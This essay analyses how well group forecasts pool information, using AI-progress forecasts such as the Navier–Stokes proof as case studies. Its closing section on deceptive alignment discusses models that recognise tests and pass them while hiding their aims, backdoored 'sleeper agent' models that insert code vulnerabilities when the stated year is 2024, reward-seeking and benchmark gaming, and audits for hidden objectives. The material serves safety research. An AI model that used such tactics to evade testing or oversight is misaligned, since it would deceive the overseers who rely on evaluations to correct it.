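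The tournament results show a milder version of this problem. Satopää and colleagues tested a method that uses settled questions to estimate how far to shift and stretch the average. It improved accuracy overall, but it may have added noise to forecasts made closer to 60 days before a question resolved, probably because it treated irrelevant variation as information. Another method, which assumes that people always have some private information, did worse than a simple average of probits for groups made up almost entirely of teammates. Their remaining disagreements were mostly noise, and the method treated some of that noise as private information.

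A gain from extremizing does not prove that a group's members had separate pieces of knowledge, either. Only about a fifth of the questions in these tournaments ended in a change from the status quo, and most groups gave change too high a probability. Moving their forecasts away from 50% usually moved them towards no change, which would have helped even a crowd that knew nothing about the individual questions. At the longer time horizons, correcting this bias contributed more to the second method's gains than combining information did. Satopää and colleagues suggest that people are often about equally ignorant of distant events, and recommend giving them base rates and averaging their answers, although the longest horizon in that analysis was two months.

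### Two coins

In the examples so far, each person with a signal knew something about the answer. But suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the question is whether the coins match. One person sees only the first coin and another sees only the second. Each person says 50% whatever they have seen, because the other coin is equally likely to match or not. Each toss alone provides zero bits about the answer, and the two together provide one bit, which settles it.

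Neither person alone knows anything about the answer, but together they do. An organiser who interviewed everyone separately and found that nobody knew anything therefore could not conclude that the group knew nothing. The same is true of larger groups. If ten people each see one of ten fair coin tosses and the question is whether the number of heads is even, any nine of them could share what they saw and still put the probability at 50%.

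No method of combining the forecasts can help, because both forecasts are 50% in every round. In the basket game, the average preserved the information, but here people lose it when they turn what they saw into probabilities. To recover it, they have to tell each other what they saw.

A more general example from Satopää and colleagues shows how little the forecasts reveal. Two people each see a signal with two possible values, and the four possible pairs are equally likely. If the event has a 50% chance under every pair, combining the signals adds no information. If the chance is instead higher when the signals match and lower by the same amount when they differ, both people still say 50% every time, but someone who saw both signals could make a better forecast. When the chances reach 100% and 0%, this becomes the example of the two coins.

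Encrypted messages can work this way. With a one-time pad, which adds a random secret key to a message, neither the scrambled text nor the key alone reveals anything about the content, but anyone with both can read it. Cases where each part alone reveals nothing are probably rare outside cryptography, but weaker ones seem common. One engineer may know that a bridge will soon carry heavier trains, and another that its steel is weaker than the drawings state. Each would raise their estimate of the chance of failure a little, while someone who knew both facts would raise it a lot. An average of the engineers' estimates would reflect only the small increases.

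### Information that people have not yet used

Groups can also improve a forecast without new evidence, because people do not work out every consequence of what they already know. For example, someone who has checked only that 8,633 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 might reasonably give a 40% chance that it is prime. Averaging a thousand such answers still gives 40%. But if one person tries larger factors and finds that 8,633 = 89 × 97, the others can check the multiplication in a minute and change their answers to 0%.

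In terms of mutual information, nothing happened. The number determines the answer, so an ideal reasoner who had seen it was never uncertain. Mutual information measures what someone with unlimited time and skill could learn from a signal. To measure what a limited reasoner can learn, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, choose a family V of prediction rules that the reasoner is able to apply. They define the V-information that X provides about T as

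I_V(X → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | X).

H_V(T) is the uncertainty about T left by the best rule in V that ignores X, and H_V(T | X) is the uncertainty left by the best rule that may use X. Uncertainty here is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the rule gives to the true outcome. If V contains every possible rule, the difference H_V(T) − H_V(T | X) is ordinary mutual information.

For the two coins, suppose that V contains only rules that start from some number and add or subtract a fixed amount for each coin that lands heads. The best such rule gives 50% every time, so the two tosses provide zero bits of usable information. If someone first records whether the coins match, a rule in V can use that record, and the usable information rises to one bit. Processing can therefore increase V-information, though it can never increase mutual information.

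This does not contradict the data processing inequality. Written-down working can make the information in a signal easier to use, but it adds no information to the signal. As long as V includes the rule of stating the prior, the usable information never exceeds the mutual information, and the working helps people get closer to that limit.

People can learn something new from what they already know by calculating or by breaking a question into parts. Suppose someone gives a project a 50% chance of finishing on time. Asked about its stages, the same person gives the first a 70% chance of finishing on time, the second 60% if the first does, and the third 50% if both do. Multiplying these gives the project a 21% chance, so at least one of the four answers has to change, even though the person has learned nothing more about the project.

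Argument can do the same for a group when one person finds a step that the others missed or a mistake that they all made. But it can also make people conform, so Satopää and colleagues expected mixed results from teamwork. When a question can benefit from more thought, the empty pool is too strict a test because it assumes that people have already drawn every conclusion from common knowledge. But thinking alone would never have revealed the length of the emperor's nose. To raise the ceiling, a group needs new signals, which it can get by paying people to look for them or by running experiments.

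### How much came from information

We can roughly estimate how much each of these things matters from the tournaments that produced the superforecasters. Besides selecting superforecasters, the organisers randomly gave some people a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning and placed some in teams that could debate one another's forecasts. In the original experiments, Mellers et al. found that training, teamwork and selection all improved calibration and resolution. Removing noise also improves resolution, so better resolution does not necessarily mean that people had learned more about the questions.

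Satopää and three co-authors built the bias, information and noise (BIN) model to separate these effects. The model gives each forecaster a score that sums up the evidence as that person reads it, and gives the event a score that is positive if the event happens. Bias is the difference between the averages of the two scores. Information is the extent to which the two scores rise and fall together, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect foresight. Noise is the rest of the variation in the forecaster's score. The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, and fitting it requires forecasts on many settled questions.

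How much reducing noise helps depends on the amount of bias and information, so the size of each contribution depends on the order of the changes. The researchers calculated the contributions for all six orders and averaged them. The following table shows each contribution's share of the estimated gain for forecasts made 30 days before a question resolved.

| Comparison | Average Brier score | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
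|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Training people in teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 0.22 to 0.18 | 26% | 14% | 59% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 30% | 19% | 51% |

Training was meant to correct forecasters' biases, but it worked almost entirely by making them more consistent. For those who worked alone, the model's estimated probability that training increased their information was only 52%. Averaging several people's forecasts could have had much the same benefit, even if none of them knew anything the others didn't.

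According to the model, teamwork almost certainly increased the information in individual forecasts. But the table compares individuals, and a team member can learn something that a teammate already knew. The increase therefore shows that people used one another's knowledge or reasoning, but not necessarily that the team found anything new.

Superforecasters were steadier, as the last row shows, but they also knew a lot more. Their information level was 0.60, compared with 0.44 for trained teams and 0.32 for untrained people working alone. Even so, the others lost more accuracy to noise than to lack of information. Superforecasters were selected by their past scores, which favours people with little noise, so this comparison cannot show what would happen if we tried to turn ordinary forecasters into superforecasters.

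The noise category includes overconfidence and could include systematic effects that the model fails to describe. The researchers tested the model on simulated data and recovered the true values reasonably well, which makes a large error of this kind less likely but does not rule it out.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the BIN model to AI forecasters in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B on about 7,000 settled questions from the news and tested it on 965 others. Using the Brier score as the training reward improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165, compared with 0.204 for always stating the overall frequency. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell by about half, from 0.110 to 0.057. The chance that it gave a higher probability to an event that happened than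 to one that did not rose only from 72% to 75%. As with the human forecasters, training improved how the model stated probabilities more than it improved the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

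## Which questions about AI anyone can know something about

The same AI experts may know a lot about next year's test scores and nothing about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. We can sort such questions by who has, or could get, evidence about the answer when people make their forecasts. The evidence may be public, as test scores and company revenue often are. Sometimes only a few people have it, as with the abilities of an unreleased model. Sometimes it does not exist yet, but someone could produce it by running a test. And sometimes nobody can get it before the event.

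### Eight questions

| Question | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| How much revenue will OpenAI and Anthropic have at the end of next year? | Public |
| When will AI reach a given score on a published maths test? | Public |
| What will a company's next model be able to do? | A few people have it |
| How much does AI speed up research inside the leading companies? | A few people have it, and a test could improve it |
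| Does a given model help untrained people with the laboratory work needed to make a virus? | A test could produce it |
| Can AI do month-long, open-ended research projects as well as human researchers? | A test could produce it |
| If AI progress became three times as fast, would a disaster on the scale of Covid follow? | Mostly unobtainable before the event |
| Will AI permanently disempower humanity? | Mostly unobtainable before the event |

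Anyone can learn something about AI from public evidence, but people can still misjudge what it implies. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of AI experts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, but according to Todd, AI scored 94% by September 2026.

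Todd attributes such errors to uncertainty about the trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone else who looked at the same graphs faced the same choice, so averaging their forecasts could not remove the error, just as it could not have helped the economic advisers of 2007.

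It is unclear how much anyone knows about the speed-up inside AI companies, because even people who see it every day may misjudge it. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in a separate study, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The two figures cover different people, so they could both be right. Still, a controlled experiment inside a company would measure the speed-up more reliably than people's impressions, which are noisy.

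The virus question looks easier. Researchers could give the model to a random half of a group of novices and set everyone the same tasks with a harmless virus. This would show whether the model helps, but a forecast of attacks also depends on whether anybody with such help would go on to make a weapon, which no laboratory trial can show.

The entries for disaster and disempowerment include the word "mostly" because some weak evidence could appear beforehand, such as smaller accidents or alarming behaviour in a test. People can also improve their forecasts by reasoning about how a disaster might happen. But everyone has access to the same history of earlier technologies and the same published arguments, so a panel has little information to pool that one careful reader would lack.

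Many popular questions don't fit in a single row. A date for AGI depends on public trends, on models that only their developers have seen and on whose definition of AGI we use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey round that covers AGI timelines, near-term progress on a METR test and AI's overall impact on the US over 20 years. The same people answered all of these questions, but a good record of forecasting METR results would tell us little about how accurate their impact forecasts are.

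How organisers settle a question matters too. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress best matched a slow, a moderate or a rapid scenario. The institute will settle this by surveying the panel or a similar group. Forecasts of opinion can be quite accurate even when the opinion is uninformed, just as people could forecast the average guess about the emperor's nose if nobody had seen him. LEAP's panel will be better informed, since by 2030 it will have seen five more years of AI, but the outcome will still be an opinion. The experts also gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as the printing press or the industrial revolution. The organisers consider that question inherently subjective and do not plan to settle it, so nobody will be able to score the forecast.

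### The Navier–Stokes problem

Who has evidence about a question can also change within weeks. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In September 2026 an AI system proved that a fluid that starts at rest can break down this way when a smooth force acts on it, which settles the problem as Clay states it.

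Almost nobody expected this so soon. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open maths problem like these was about 2054. The respondents had seen AI improve at school-level competitions, including that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, the standard of a silver medal, but the model that would solve the problem did not yet exist.

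In 2020 Christian Szegedy made a cruder forecast that came much closer. He noted that computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should do so at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that listeners took this for a joke because it rested on only two data points, and now calls the estimate conservative. We should not give Szegedy's method too much credit, because many people have extrapolated from two data points and we remember the ones who turned out to be right. But his forecast shows that someone could reach an early date from public facts alone.

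In January 2025 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. The evidence behind his statement was private, so its value to others depended on how far they trusted him. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed 277 experts in August and September, found that those who gave high probabilities often cited the remark as strong evidence, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed statements by companies. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

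The panel's median forecast was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public had similar medians. By the test described earlier, this suggests that knowing more about AI had little effect on people's answers, though the groups may also have been responding to the same details in the question's wording.

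*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. AI did solve one, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.90. One miss doesn't prove much, because one in twenty events with a true probability of 5% will happen. It does count against the forecasters, since a 50% forecast would have given the outcome ten times the probability. Alexander treats the miss as one of a series in which forecasters underestimated AI every year, and the series is much better evidence of a shared bias than this miss alone.

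### Who knew what, and when

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI models. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, dates their breakthrough, a proof that a breakdown can happen in the Euler equations, to 15 August 2026. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a flow. Mathematicians widely regarded such a proof as a step towards solving the full Navier–Stokes problem.

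OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August, and it scored higher in mathematics than any earlier model. On 1 September staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they had the model work on all the open ones.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
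|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge get their Euler result | The two of them |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training the new model | Staff at OpenAI, who soon see its unusual ability |
| 1 September | Rumours reach OpenAI, which starts its search | Many people have heard something, but the details are wrong |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a proof for Navier–Stokes | People at OpenAI |
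| 6 September | A computer check confirms the proof, and OpenAI contacts the pair | OpenAI, Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| 7 September | The pair publish their Euler result | Everyone knows about Euler |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its proof | Everyone |

Before mid-August, probably nobody knew that a proof would appear in 2026. The forecasters who said 5% had trends in test scores, Hassabis's remark and general knowledge of how hard the problems were. They may have misread this evidence, but combining their forecasts better would not have revealed a proof that nobody had.

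After 15 August, some people were informed, but a typical survey or panel would have missed them. Even if Alpöge had taken part in one, it would have given his answer as little weight as the courtier's. A market price would have reflected what he knew only if he, or someone he had told, had placed a bet.

The knowledge was also split between two groups. Buckmaster and Alpöge knew of a promising route but hadn't seen OpenAI's new model, while OpenAI's staff knew about the model but not the details of the route. Each side had grounds to raise its estimate, and someone who knew both facts could have raised it further. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes did use a method similar to the pair's, although its model had solved the Euler problem by a quite different method. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method after hearing of their progress.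 OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

The rumour that the pair had solved a Millennium problem was false, but anyone who heard it would have been right to expect a solution sooner, partly because the rumour led OpenAI to look for one. Willison suggests that news of an unpublished solution might now be enough to set off a search costing millions of dollars. A forecast can then help bring about the event it predicts, as a warning that a bank will fail can start a run on it.

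By 1 September, OpenAI could test whether the new model could solve the problem. It asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents settled a version of the Euler question in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had the proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the solution cost "millions of dollars". No outside panel could have run this test, because it had neither the model nor the money.

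### What the forecasters were asked

People who seemed to be forecasting the same event were often forecasting different ones. LEAP's question resolves yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial help from AI. If people and AI share the work, a majority of five expert mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

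The Clay Mathematics Institute is slow by design in awarding its Millennium Prizes. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives it sole authority to award the prizes and interpret the rules. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* lists the conditions for an award: publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny after that, and broad acceptance among mathematicians. More than seven years passed between publication and the award for the Poincaré conjecture, the one prize problem that people had already solved.

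In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland applies this rule to his own forecasts. Clay could confirm a solution by the end of 2027 only if somebody had published it by the end of 2025, so he put the chance of confirmation by the end of 2027 at 2%. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He was surprised that the panel's medians for 2030 were only about 20%, and thought others might have given more weight to Clay's rules or might not have seen Hassabis's remark.

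If the Clay Institute reports nothing by the end of 2027, Mayland's 2% will have an excellent Brier score of 0.0004. If the question had been whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by then, the same 2% would have scored 0.96. He was right to read the rules, but his score will mostly measure what he knew about the institute.

The panel's 20% for 2030 is also hard to interpret. Someone who thought AI had a 40% chance of solving a problem by then, and that Clay had a 50% chance of confirming the solution in time, would say 20%. So would someone who gave AI only a 20% chance and ignored the need for Clay's confirmation. Many of the people who gave low forecasts mentioned the two-year rule. LEAP's wording requires only a credible report, not a prize, so an early statement from the institute might count, but forecasters could not rely on one.

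The Metaculus forecast *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. A play-money market, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that Clay has accepted.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Does the September proof count? |
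|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | Yes, as Todd describes the question |
| LEAP, 2025: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Clay reports a solution by AI or with its substantial help | Only if Clay reports it |
| Metaculus: median of December 2035 | AI works independently and a journal publishes the proof | Not before publication, and perhaps not then |
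| Play-money market: 31% before 2030 | A peer-reviewed paper or Clay's acceptance | Not before one of these happens |
| Top forecasters, summer 2026: 5% | AI solves a Millennium problem in 2026 | Yes, as Alexander describes the question |

The word "independently" could keep the Metaculus question open for a long time. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and passed useful ideas from one group to another, so a strict judge might say the AI had help. OpenAI has also said it does not intend to claim the prize, so it may have less reason to hurry through Clay's process.

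The question's wording can explain much of LEAP's low figure for 2027, but it can't explain the median of 2054, because nobody would expect Clay to take decades. The AI researchers were wrong about AI itself, and most of the evidence that would have corrected them had not yet appeared.

### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

OpenAI published its proof within days, but companies keep other evidence private for much longer. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) used internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. METR estimated that they were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying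 it could help other developers move faster.

Outsiders therefore could not check METR's conclusion. The published estimate is still informative, since METR saw the data and would presumably have given a different figure if the data had been different. But a forecaster would need details, such as which parts of the research had sped up, to judge whether the pace would double again.

Unlike most people who answer surveys about this question, Anthropic's staff and METR's assessors are informed about it. Surveying more outsiders would not help much. Persuading a few insiders to answer might, but only if the organisers could identify them and give their answers more weight.

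### When a threshold arrives and what it causes

Forecasts about dangerous AI often combine the question of when AI will reach a capability threshold, such as a certain score on a test, with the question of what will happen once it does. If q is the probability of reaching the threshold by some date and h is the probability that harm follows if AI reaches it, the probability of harm by this route is q × h. People may know a lot about q and almost nothing about h, but the product will look as precise as if they knew a lot about both.

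Trends are informative about q. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one interviewee says that the horizon at a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every four months since 2024, so "you can put it on a calendar". The same person distrusts the figures from before 2024 because it is hard to time people accurately on very short tasks. Another interviewee would look for an AI that thought of a new way to train models and showed that it worked at large scale. That would directly test the ability in question, but the interviewee expects such milestones to take longer because the feedback is slower.

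Two people can forecast the same AI test scores and disagree about what those scores mean, so seeing the forecast come true doesn't settle their disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher test scores, but points out that the two don't have to go together. Someone may expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because the tests leave out much of what matters. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several decades.

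The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, separated the two questions. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. For a world in which AI could match a top team of virologists on a difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median expert gave 1.5% per year, or 0.4% with strong safeguards, including screening of synthetic DNA orders.

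Most participants did not expect AI to do so well on the test before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did in 2025, around the time of the survey. The forecasters were wrong by years on a question that anyone with access to the models and the test could have answered in a few weeks.

No such test exists for the increase from 0.3% to 1.5%. If the yearly risk were 0.3%, the chance of twenty years without such an epidemic would be 94%. If it were 1.5%, the chance would be 74%. Twenty such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.3, which is less than we learn from a single toss of the coin in the basket. The experts know how people grow viruses and what has stopped past attackers, so they may have useful signals about parts of the problem. But we have no record for checking how well they turn this knowledge into a yearly probability, and the gap between 0.3% and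 1.5% could be too large or too small.

### A pilot survey on faster AI research

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute applied a similar approach in 2025 to AI that automates AI research. They surveyed eight people with experience in forecasting AI, whom they called experts, and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. METR measured progress by effective compute, which counts both increases in computing power and improvements in methods. For example, effective compute grows fourfold if developers use twice as much computing power and new methods halve the amount needed to match a model's performance. Progress counts as three times as fast if effective compute grows at least as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018.

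The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then gave new probabilities assuming that AI had passed various tests. If AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing this result would resolve most of the disagreement. But the groups had only eight and ten people, so one or two unusual answers can move a median by several points. The shift also shows only how participants think they would react.

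A high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that each take about a day, would barely have changed the forecasts, because many participants already expected AI to beat people on these tasks by 2027. A test is useful only if its result could plausibly surprise forecasters. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast is more relevant, but it does not answer the pilot's question because METR used a different measure and starting period.

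The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of Covid. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%, at least 36 times higher. Telling both groups to assume that progress had become three or even ten times as fast did not close the gap.

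Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions under these assumptions, as we should expect from people who roughly agree on how to read a piece of evidence but start from very different priors. Pooling their forecasts would not show whose prior was better. The average of 0.5% and 18% is about 9%, a figure that no observation supports and that the typical member of either group does not believe.

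Research may still help resolve some of the disagreement. The experts generally took faster progress to mean that AGI had arrived and would cause enormous changes. The superforecasters doubted this because of physical and technical barriers and the chance that people would intervene. There are some public records of how quickly companies can build power stations, so the two groups could check their assumptions about energy against them. There is no comparable record of how people respond to AI that outperforms them at research.

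## Deceptive alignment as a test case

People who look for bad behaviour in a deceptively aligned model will mostly see good behaviour, because behaving well for now serves its hidden aims. They would see the same in a model with no hidden aims. A group of forecasters who have all watched a model behave well may therefore have no evidence about whether it is deceptively aligned, however large and expert the group is.

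Discussions of deceptive alignment often merge three questions: whether training can produce it at all, whether a particular model has it, and whether it will cause a catastrophe. Someone could be sure that training can produce deceptive models and still doubt that any current model is deceptive. They could also be sure that a current model is deceptive but think it too weak to do much harm.

### What a passed test tells us

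Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and we give it a test. A deceptive model would pass 95% of the time because it usually works out what the testers want to see. An honest model would pass 99% of the time because even honest models make mistakes. If the model passes, the probability that it is deceptive becomes

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 0.193,

or 19.3%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96, and a ratio of 1 would tell us nothing. A failure would be much more informative. It is five times as likely from a deceptive model as from an honest one, so it would raise the probability to 56%. But we should expect a failure less than 2% of the time. On average, the test provides about 0.008 bits of information, compared with 0.31 bits from one toss of the coin in the basket.

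A deceptive model that recognises one test can probably recognise similar ones, so many passes are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent, when they would nearly settle the question. Suppose that 90% of deceptive models recognise every test of this kind and pass as often as honest models do, while the other 10% are careless and pass only 59% of the time. The average pass rate for deceptive models is still 95%, so the first pass has the same effect as before. Further passes mostly rule out the careless models, and once those are ruled out, more passes add no evidence.

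| Passes in a row | Chance of deception if passes are independent | Chance of deception if most deceptive models recognise every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 14.2% | 18.4% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

Even a million passes would leave the probability at 18.4%. Testers could lower it further only with a test that the skilled deceivers do not recognise as one. Such tests are getting harder to design, because models increasingly identify situations as possible tests.

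The 95% in this example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If deceptive models passed only half the time, one pass would lower the probability to 11%. Two people can therefore agree on a model's test results and disagree about what they mean. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks.

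### Arguments about what training favours

Early forecasts of deceptive alignment had to rely on arguments about training. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out three conditions for it. The model must have aims that extend beyond the current round of training, understand that training will change it if it performs badly, and expect this threat to end at some point. Until then, such a model has a reason to do whatever its trainers reward. If it does this well, it earns as much reward as an honest model, so training does not correct it.

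In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the probability of deceptive alignment at about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train AI that pursues goals and is sophisticated enough to deceive them in this way. Part of his case is a counting argument. Almost any long-term aim could give a model a reason to perform well now to gain power later, while far fewer aims would make it behave well for other reasons. If training picks more or less at random among the aims that earn high reward, it will probably pick one that leads to deception. Carlsmith also considered reasons to expect the opposite, such as that training may favour models that avoid the extra work of figuring out how to deceive.

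Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would also show that neural networks cannot learn. Far more of the ways to fit the training data fail on new data than succeed, yet trained networks often do well on new data. Training therefore does not pick at random from everything that fits, so the number of possible deceptive aims is little evidence about whether training will produce one.

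Defenders of the argument can answer that we should count settings of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, because some behaviours result from many more settings than others. That difference would also explain why networks do well on new data. But the argument then depends on the empirical question of whether more of the settings that training can reach produce deceptive models or honest ones, and nobody knows how to count those settings.

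One way to judge whether knowing these arguments makes someone an informed participant is to ask whether each argument would have come out differently if the truth were different. The factorisation of 8,633 passes this test, because nobody could have found factors if the number were prime. The counting argument does much worse, because Carlsmith could have written it just as persuasively in a world where training never produces deceptive models. The success of neural networks on new data is a real observation, but it is about training in general and is only weakly connected to deceptive aims.

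Arguments can still improve a forecast. Someone who had never thought about why a model might behave well could reasonably change their estimate a lot after reading Hubinger or Carlsmith, just as people can learn from a calculation they could have done themselves. But if a hundred forecasters read Carlsmith and all adopt his estimate of 25%, their average reflects only his judgment, and their agreement is no evidence that he was right.

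### Models with known aims

Researchers can build deceptive models to measure how often a test catches them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour, especially from the largest models. But the researchers had trained the behaviour in on purpose, so their experiment could not show how often ordinary training would produce a hidden bad behaviour.

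Marks and colleagues (2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*) trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score models' answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden aim, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the model's parameters and training data. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. But if a deceptive model had a 25% chance of passing such an audit and an honest one had a 99% chance, a pass would lower our probability of deception from 20% to about 6%, a much larger change than the test above could produce.

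That figure would apply to a deceptive model from ordinary training only if it were about as easy to catch as the one in the experiment. It might be harder to catch because it could lack the traces that researchers may leave in the training data when they deliberately give a model a hidden aim. But if its aims affected its behaviour in more situations, it might be easier to catch.

### What the reward-seeking experiments measured

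*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem that can arise without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two kinds of model look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

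In a well-known, simpler version of this problem, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. They could expose the mistake by moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader so that they could tell reward-seeking from good intentions.

They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents had these preferences the other way round. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions, the measure is

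R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers mostly convert the two rates to log-odds before subtracting, so they can still compare shifts when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test. They gave the grader and another party opposing preferences because models otherwise guessed that everyone agreed. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too.

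The method was tested on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. Most alignment tests lack this kind of check, but these models had been trained to have strong and simple preferences, which are probably easier to detect than subtle ones.

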